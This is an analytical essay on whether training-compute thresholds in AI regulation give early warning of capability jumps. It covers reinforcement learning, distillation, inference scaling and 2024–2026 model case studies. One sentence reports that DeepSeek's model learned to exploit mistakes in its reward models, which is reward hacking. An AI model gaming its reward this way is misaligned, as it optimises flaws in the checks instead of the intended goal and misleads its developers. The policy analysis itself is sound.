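Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has recently produced much larger gains per operation than additional pretraining. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. On Anthropic's capability index, o1 is 15.5 points ahead. Results from the Llama models suggest that if OpenAI had instead spent 10% more compute on pretraining, it would have gained only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the similar Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from reinforcement learning, because o1 also uses more computation for each answer.

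The advantage may not last as companies spend more. Toby Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in computation at run time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord calculated that, at that rate, matching the run-time gain through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the graphs contain few data points, and that better methods have probably improved the returns since then.

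Khatri and colleagues studied these returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

S = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here S is the share of problems the model solves, S₀ its share at the start, and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the method approaches, M the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore produce a large improvement or almost none, depending on where on the curve the developer starts.

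The ceiling depends on the method. When the researchers calculated the network's last layer more precisely, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems. Once they had settled on a stable method, they fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. A developer could use such a curve to anticipate its own model's gains on similar problems.

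Officials cannot assume a standard ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in small models, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew, because reinforcement learning became worthwhile only once the pretrained model was good enough. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model, in which the best share first rises with the budget and later falls.

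### Learning from other models

Reinforcement learning at least changes the model that the company reports, but other methods use computation on a different model, and a simple count leaves that computation out.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. The student can copy the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, or train on text that the teacher has generated. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that the compute behind a student includes training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's outputs. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student.

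DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune other companies' open models, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so three passes through them with a 32-billion-parameter model take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reports that the smaller models acquired strong reasoning abilities. DeepSeek-V3 itself also learned from an R1-series model. The company lists only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, which cannot include the training of that R1-series model.

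Synthetic data is training material that models generate, such as text from a teacher model, invented problems or entire practice environments. Producing the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pretraining, though Epoch AI considers that an extreme case. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make programming tasks, in which an agent deletes a feature from working software and the model in training has to rebuild it. The software's existing tests then check the result. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

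Models sometimes learn from other models by accident. DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. No developer could work out how much of another company's compute contributed to those pages.

The usual counts also leave out the compute for building reward models, as Epoch AI points out. These models can score answers that no program can check, such as essays, and the quality of their scores affects what the main model learns. DeepSeek trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and another to score safety. It avoided reward models for reasoning problems, partly because the main model learned to exploit their mistakes.

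### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the teacher has ten times as many active parameters. Producing outputs for one token takes the teacher about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on that token takes the student about 6. The teacher therefore uses 20/6, or about 3.3, times as much compute per token as the student.

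Generating a tenth of the student's training tokens would take the teacher about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating all of them would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's own training.

| What the rule counts | Teacher supplies a tenth of the tokens | Teacher supplies all the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's outputs | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
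| Also the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The same student can therefore fall below the European threshold, between the European and American ones, or above both. If the teacher's training counted, a company that made ten students from one teacher would report ten models above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although it had done only one run of that size. Officials would receive many more notices and almost no additional information about the frontier. A company that bought training data generated by a competitor's model might not know the teacher's compute.

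Leaving out a student often does little harm to early warning. A student usually does no better than its teacher, so if the company has already reported the teacher, officials have been warned of the new capability. The omission matters more if the teacher was in another country, or if the company uses reinforcement learning to improve the student until it overtakes the teacher. It also matters to officials worried about the spread of capabilities, because a small model is cheaper to run and easier to copy.

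### What the laws count

President Biden's order counted the compute used for pretraining and post-training but, according to Epoch AI, not the compute used to generate synthetic data. The AI Act's recital does count synthetic data generation, including a teacher model's outputs when they are used as synthetic data, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Cursor's additional training used between five and six times as much compute as all the training before it, so Cursor would easily qualify. The original Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was at most 15% of Composer 2.5's total training compute, Composer 2.5 took at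 least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold even though its base model was well below it.

If another company had applied the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero to DeepSeek's base model, it would have added a few per cent to the compute, too little to make it the provider of a new model. A test based on the size of the modification can therefore miss important changes that use little compute.

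California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone is below 10^26 FLOP, but the total under SB 53 is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 does not require notice of training runs, but a notification law could use the same definition. The definition does not mention teacher models or synthetic data.

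The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any student of a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. At the price DeepSeek gives for pretraining V3, the student in the worked example would cost about $8 million and so be covered. This rule avoids adding the teacher's compute to every student, but it works only if officials can find out where a student's training data came from. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the June clause is better treated as an example of a possible rule than as current New York law.

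### Why a complete total can still mislead

Counting reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining partly fixes premise 3. This matters most when later training is a large share of the total, as with Composer 2.5, because a count of pretraining alone could miss the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use pretraining compute as their example of a measure that can go wrong when regulators tie a rule to one use of computing power. Including reinforcement learning corrects that specific mistake. Including synthetic data counts some of the compute behind distilled models, though companies will still disagree about how much of the teacher model's compute to include.

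But a sum counts all operations equally. Suppose a company pretrained last year's model with 10^26 FLOP and added 10^24 of reinforcement learning. This year it starts from the same pretrained model and uses 10^25 for reinforcement learning instead. Its reported total rises from 1.01 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26, or 9%. Officials applying the Llama models' rate would expect a gain of about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Yet reinforcement learning compute has grown tenfold, roughly the increase that OpenAI made between o1 and o3, when Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points. Other changes may have contributed to that rise, but the reported total would give officials little warning of a gain that large.

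Epoch AI warns that researchers do not know how much each use of compute contributes to capability, or how the uses affect one another. The effect of reinforcement learning, for example, depends on the pretrained model and the quality of the rewards.

Reporting each stage separately would at least reveal the tenfold increase. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers also divide reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. The same total can produce many attempts from a small model or fewer from a large one, with different effects. Officials with this breakdown could see that a company had changed its approach, but they would still need the company's own test results to judge whether the next tenfold increase was likely to bring a large gain or almost none.

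## Capability gained by running a model longer or in many copies

Even if a company reported every stage of training separately, its report would leave out inference-time compute, the computation anyone spends running the finished model. More of it can make the same model better at a task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of their thresholds imposes a duty based on inference compute. Premise 3, that the reported figure covers the compute that produced the capability, therefore fails for any ability that comes from running a model longer or in more copies. How much this matters depends on how large those gains can be.

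### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams

A model with N active parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it writes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a term for relating the new token to the text before it, and this term grows with the length of that text.

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write more before it answers, as reasoning models do. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this process, in which a step that succeeds with probability r on each try succeeds within t tries with probability:

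1 − (1 − r)^t

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on a single try, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. This calculation assumes that the model recognises a success and builds on it, which real models do imperfectly.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and select one of the answers. If a program can check the answers, the same formula applies to whole attempts, and one success in a thousand is enough. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the score is 50% with either one answer or 101 answers per question.

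Agents can also work as a team. The largest published example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

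### Measured gains

The two graphs of o1's AIME scores that Toby Ord compared come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale, and in both the score rises in a roughly straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that steady gains on such a scale require exponentially rising costs. In the run-time graph, the score rose by about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so if gaining the first 30 points raised the cost of an answer from $1 to $10, gaining the next 30 would raise it to $100.

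Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that the compute axis of the training graph covers only the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pretraining. The graph therefore doesn't show how o1's score relates to the total training compute reported in a notice.

OpenAI also published scores for single answers and for the most common of 64 answers:

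| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, vote of 64 | o1, one answer | o1, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Biology questions in GPQA Diamond | 61.6% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Choosing o1's most common answer from 64 attempts took 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. It raised the model's score on AIME, a math competition, by 9 points but barely changed its science score. When a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers instead, the AIME score reached 93%.

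Being able to check answers helped even more in programming. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when a program selected the most promising ones and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the contest's own tests in effect did the checking, and the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

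Extra inference-time compute helped less on some tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported only modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Three months later, OpenAI's o3 did much better while using up to 10,000 times as much computation as the small model o1-mini. But o3 was also better trained, so inference-time compute explains only part of the difference.

In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues fitted curves to the results of Llama 3 models on a mathematics test. The share of problems that a model solved at least once kept rising with the number of attempts, while the score from majority voting soon levelled off. Their formula also allows for problems that a model will never solve.

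The 2026 mathematics results show that agents can use far more computation productively, but not how capability grows with computation. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The Navier–Stokes effort used up to 176 times as many agent-hours. OpenAI also gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution and switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so nobody can tell how much the extra agent-hours contributed.

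### The exchange rate between inference and training

The most widely discussed estimate of how much training compute inference can replace comes from Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that amounts to:

Equivalent training compute = C × M^0.7

Here C is the model's training compute and M is the factor by which the user increases inference-time compute. Ten times as much inference is equivalent to about five times as much pretraining. A later version of the essay, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives a range of 3 to 10 times instead. The table applies these rates to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

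| Increase in inference | At the low rate | At Ord's rule of thumb | At the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100-fold | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 10,000-fold | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

On these numbers, a model with a tenth of the European threshold's compute could perform like one above the American threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, even a 4- to 13-fold increase in inference-time compute beyond the usual growth would have the same effect as the 2.5- to 6-fold larger training run that a capability jump seems to need, without changing the training compute.

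The rates are uncertain because they come from work done before reasoning models existed, by Jones in 2021 and by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023, and because they vary greatly by model and task. By the rule of thumb, taking a vote among 64 of GPT-4o's answers should have been worth an 18-fold increase in training compute, but it raised the model's AIME score by only 4 points.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is at the other extreme. Ord reports that it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player, when its network chose moves directly. When the same network guided a search through possible future moves, the rating was 5,185, far above any human's. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which makes it unusually suitable for search. Ord expects language models to gain most on tasks with checkable answers and on those that take people a long time.

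Ord also notes that gains often stop after inference-time compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. In 2025, companies were already raising the amount of compute at which gains stop, as o3 showed.

Better training can also make extra inference more useful. Suppose one model succeeds at a step 2% of the time and a better-trained one 4% of the time. The gap is 2 percentage points with a single try, but with 50 independent tries, the first model succeeds at least once 64% of the time and the second 87%. No single exchange rate between training and inference compute can capture this, because the benefit of each depends partly on the other.

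### How much computation the Navier–Stokes proof took

A government might try to repair premise 3 by adding inference-time compute to the training total. The Navier–Stokes proof makes a useful test, since OpenAI reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving it. The company has not published the model's size, so the 100 billion active parameters used here are an invented figure. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the total is:

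(1.3 × 10^11) × 2 × (10^11) = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

If all 10,000 agents instead wrote 50 tokens a second for 88 hours, also an invented speed, the total would be 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Under either assumption, the proof took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of 10^26. If the company had reported a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, adding the proof would have raised the figure to 2.0003 × 10^26.

The calculation omits several things:

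- It leaves out the tokens that the agents read. If they read 20 for every one they wrote, the total would be about 21 times as high, though storing and reusing earlier calculations would save some of that.
- It ignores the cost of relating tokens to each other. In a network with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, and a text of 100,000 tokens, this would roughly double the cost of each new token.
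- It does not count the programs that the agents ran, or the further 17 hours in which GPT-6 Astra turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.
- It excludes work on other problems, which brought the total to about 300 billion tokens.

The price gives a rough upper limit on the compute used. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800 chips, $10 million would rent 5 million chip-hours. At a fifth of their top speed, those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of 10^26.

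If the reported total included everyone's use of a model, rather than its use in one project, it would mostly measure the model's popularity. Generating three tokens takes about as much computation as training on one, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would match its training compute after generating 45 trillion. If customers generated a trillion tokens a day, the reported total would double in about six weeks without the model having improved.

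### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord argues that a training threshold is meant to separate potentially dangerous models from the rest permanently, before anyone uses them. This works if a model's abilities are largely settled by the end of training. If users can raise those abilities later, a model well below the threshold can behave like one above it.

The first such cases might involve only a few important tasks. Pretraining a larger model makes every answer more expensive, whereas a user can increase inference a hundred-thousandfold on just one valuable problem. Ord points out that this also matters if a model is stolen. A thief would have to pay for a lot of computation to serve millions of customers, but may need high performance on only a few questions to get help with a chemical weapon.

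Ord argues that including inference in the threshold would not solve the problem, because the rule would then apply to particular uses of a model as well as to the model itself. The same model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests the rule could instead cover every model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus those above 10^24 that have been trained to benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 would have been in the second group. This rule would be more complicated, and officials would have to decide what counts as training for long reasoning.

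Inference scaling could also give governments more time. If a new ability requires 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and each task costs up to 100 times as much. Officials might see the ability demonstrated while it is still too expensive for wide use. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold premium would disappear in two to three years. That delay would help with dangers that depend on wide use, but not against an attacker with one valuable target and plenty of money.

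### Strong base models and visible data centres

In the later version of the essay, Ord accepts that thresholds may still be worth keeping. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that use a lot of compute in training. The GPT-4o results support this, since GPT-4o did far worse with 64 attempts than o1 did with one. OpenAI likewise solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a new model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If a notice had covered that model's training, it would have counted as a correct warning.

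But a strong base model can fall below the threshold. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the European threshold's compute, and turning it into R1 took little more. Once such a model is public, anyone with enough chips can run it longer or in more copies, and its developer has nothing further to report.

A notice about a suitable base model may also come too late. OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August, and started the agents on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems. It had the proof on 5 September, while the model was still training. OpenAI does not specify whether the August date was the start of pretraining or of a later stage. If the AI Act's two-week limit had run from 28 August, it would have expired six days after the proof. A notice sent before September could not have mentioned the plan to use 10,000 agents, because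 OpenAI made that plan in response to the rumours.

Large-scale use of a model needs a lot of hardware, which offers another way to observe it. Ansari notes that the cloud companies renting out training clusters also serve finished models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request for billing. A government could check these records for unusually heavy use, though it would have to deal with customers' privacy and far more transactions than in training.

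This is easier for a service with millions of users than for one project. On the invented model size, the Navier–Stokes effort would have needed only about 400 to 1,700 H800 chips, running at 5 to 20% of their top speed. The upper estimate from the price is about 57,000 chips over the 88 hours, which would still have had only a little over half the capacity at which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster. Ord adds that inference is easier than training to split across several sites. Developers that run their own models on their own machines would also keep the records themselves, and users who run open models privately might leave no records. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference and found none adequate against a capable government determined to evade them.

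### Combining training and inference in one score

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a combined measure that avoids the problem of inference disappearing into a much larger training total:

Score = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is the training compute, C_inf is the inference-time compute, and a and b are weights the researchers leave unspecified. Because of the logarithms, a tenfold increase in inference compute adds the same amount to the score whether inference compute is large or tiny compared with training compute. With base-10 logarithms, a = 1, and b = 0.7, the score matches Ord's rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then score 0.4 higher than one trained with 10^26 FLOP if it used 100 times as much inference compute. The researchers call the measure imperfect but think it would help policymakers avoid underestimating what models can do.

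It is hard to choose a value for C_inf. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 million times as much. With the weights above, that difference raises the score as much as making the training run nearly half a million times larger. If the model had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, its score would be equivalent to a training run of about 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP. Nobody has measured the exchange rate between training and inference compute over such a wide range, and the plateaus that Ord describes suggest it would break down much earlier.

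If regulators set the same inference budget for every model, such as 10^18 FLOP per task, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would still depend only on training compute.

The weight b also differs between models. GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts at the AIME, while o1 had learned in training to use longer reasoning well. DeepSeek produced a similar change in R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that probably took no more than about 2% of the pretraining compute. At a fixed inference budget, this extra training compute adds less than 0.01 to the score, even though the model has become much better at using inference compute to reach correct answers. Officials relying on a formula with fixed weights would therefore miss one of the changes they most need to know about.

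Officials would learn more from a model's test results at several inference budgets than from its training FLOP figure alone. If a model's score rose from 20% to 50% when its budget increased tenfold, they would have reason to ask what a hundredfold increase would do. If the score stayed at 20%, they could worry less about that task. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference-time compute into account, and Ord recommends testing models with generous budgets. Unlike a FLOP figure, however, these results aren't available until the model exists.

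## How threshold crossings and capability jumps have matched, 2024 to 2026

If a reporting threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP had applied to every developer since 2024, only some of the models in the table below would have needed a notice. Comparing these hypothetical notices with the models' scores tests the four premises. The test is rough because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Of the three developers in the table, only DeepSeek has published enough to calculate its training compute.

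Outside estimates supply some of the missing compute figures. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that Anthropic trained the model with about 10^27 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP.

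The last column compares each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with Epoch AI's trend line at the time of release. For o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, the line is the slower trend for models without reasoning, the only one officials could have known then. For later models, it is the line that rises 14 points a year.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Notice at 10^25? | Notice at 10^26? | Points against trend |
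|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Unknown; Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's plus less than 10% | Probably | Probably not | 8 above |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 3.3 × 10^24, from DeepSeek's figures | No | No | 5 above, but 3 below o1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 2 × 10^26, from outside estimates | Yes | Probably | 2 above, but 5 below o1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Unknown; Epoch AI estimates less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Unknown | On trend |
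| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 (February to May 2026) | Unknown; Nesov thinks under 10^26 | Probably | Probably not | 2, 4 and 4 below |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 (February and June 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 6 and 7 below |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Unknown; Greenblatt speculates about 10^27 | Probably | Unknown | No Epoch AI score; 6 above on Anthropic's index |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | On trend |
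| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | 2 below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | 6 above |

Most of the entries about notices are inferences. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, so the leading companies' later flagship models probably passed it too.

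The o1 model is the clearest capability jump in the table. A 10^26 rule would probably have missed it. The Commerce Department had put that threshold above virtually every model then in use, including GPT-4o, and o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o. The o1 case counts against premise 2, that a jump needs a run above the threshold. A 10^25 rule might have produced a notice, unless OpenAI had treated o1 as an update to a model it had already reported, but the notice would have given nearly the same compute figure as for GPT-4o.

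DeepSeek-R1 followed five weeks later, trained with a third of the compute set as the European threshold. OpenAI's o1 was already 3 points ahead, so R1 did not raise the level of the best models. But it was a large jump for DeepSeek, whose score rose by 6.6 points in the 25 days between the releases of V3 and R1, after a round of reinforcement learning that took little compute. Officials would not have learned from a notification rule at either threshold that the new ability had spread to a Chinese company that publishes its models.

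### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. If training it took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the run used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold. OpenAI almost certainly trained the model while Executive Order 14110 was in force, so it may be the only model in the table whose developer had to report it to the American government.

The Llama models had gained 8 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an official who knew this and had read such a notice could have predicted GPT-4.5's result fairly well. It scored 137.6, which was 11.4 points more than the original GPT-4. tmychow made this comparison more carefully, using benchmark results from eight Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters to estimate what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve. GPT-4.5 did as well as that estimate or slightly better. This comparison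 is a little generous to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had also had nearly two years to improve its data and methods, which should have raised its scores further.

Premise 1, that larger runs bring larger gains, therefore held in a narrow sense, but the gain was not a jump. GPT-4.5 was the highest-scoring model without reasoning that Epoch AI had evaluated, but it was only 1.8 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released three weeks earlier. It was also 5 points behind o1, which was ten weeks older, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

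Other measurements gave similar results. METR tested GPT-4.5 on autonomous tasks and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. The tasks it could complete half the time were shorter than those for o1 and for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model released four months earlier. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.876, against 0.904 for o1. At OpenAI's pace of progress before 2026, a fall of that size took about 15 months. However, GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 against 142.5.

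Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than that October version of Claude and saw this as a disaster. Claude was the smaller model, so ranking the two by compute notices would have put them in the wrong order on coding, the skill OpenAI apparently cared about.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, little more than five months after GPT-4.5, and scored 150.0, which was 12.4 points higher. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training. An official who ranked the two models by their training-compute notices would have wrongly expected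 GPT-4.5 to be more capable.

Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. Its analysts think OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since the company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If so, the better model did take more compute to develop, but the notice would have left out the increase. This weakens premise 3, though counting experiments would also be problematic because many fail and others benefit several models at once.

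The mismatch between training compute and capability may also have been temporary. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively, and predicted that its next flagship model would use more compute than GPT-4.5. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is consistent with larger runs, but better data or methods could also have caused it.

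GPT-5 was not a jump by the standard used here, because it landed almost exactly on the trend line. It contrasts sharply with GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.5 was far below the trend that reasoning models had started. If training GPT-5 took more than 10^26 FLOP, its notice would have been another false alarm. Otherwise, officials would have received no notice and been right to expect nothing unusual.

### Claude Mythos Preview

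In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of what the company called a leap in hacking ability. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model arrived two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which came less than three months after Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. For defenders, better exploitation makes every known but unrepaired flaw more dangerous. Attackers would also have more places to break in if the model were better at finding flaws.

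Mythos Preview departed from trend by a similar amount on Anthropic's general capability index. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released later the same month, was only about 1 point above it. The analysis whose title refers to over eight months of progress in two months puts Mythos Preview roughly six months ahead of trend.

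It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also a jump on Epoch AI's index, because Epoch AI has not published a score for it. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the general public in June, scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview had scored the same in early April, it would have been about 3 points above the line, well within the usual scatter. An official who watched only this index, which averages 41 benchmarks, might not have noticed anything unusual about the model that worried Anthropic most.

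Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute Mythos Preview took. Greenblatt based the guess of 10^27 FLOP on the company's total computing power and thought that larger or better pretraining explained much of the improvement. Todd warns that Mythos Preview is a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it, in which case the pace could not last. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10^27 FLOP is roughly the amount to expect by 2026 from the long-run growth in training compute. The run could therefore have been unusually large for Anthropic but in line with the industry's trend.

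A research advance may also explain the gain. The same analysis quotes Anthropic on this advance, whose details the company shared with external reviewers but withheld from the public as "research-sensitive". If the advance produced most of the gain, officials would have learned little about it even from an accurate compute figure.

If Greenblatt's guess is right and Anthropic spread the run evenly over 100 days, training would have passed 10^26 FLOP on day 10, and a notice could have reached officials about three months before pretraining ended. This is the best case for compute notices in the period, because a dangerous skill really did jump, possibly from a run far above the threshold and possibly with plenty of time to prepare. Even so, the notice would have given officials only a compute figure that matched the trend, without any information about hacking.

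### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, reports the company's central claim that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic added that many took considerably less. The LessWrong user backslashN reports a later clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

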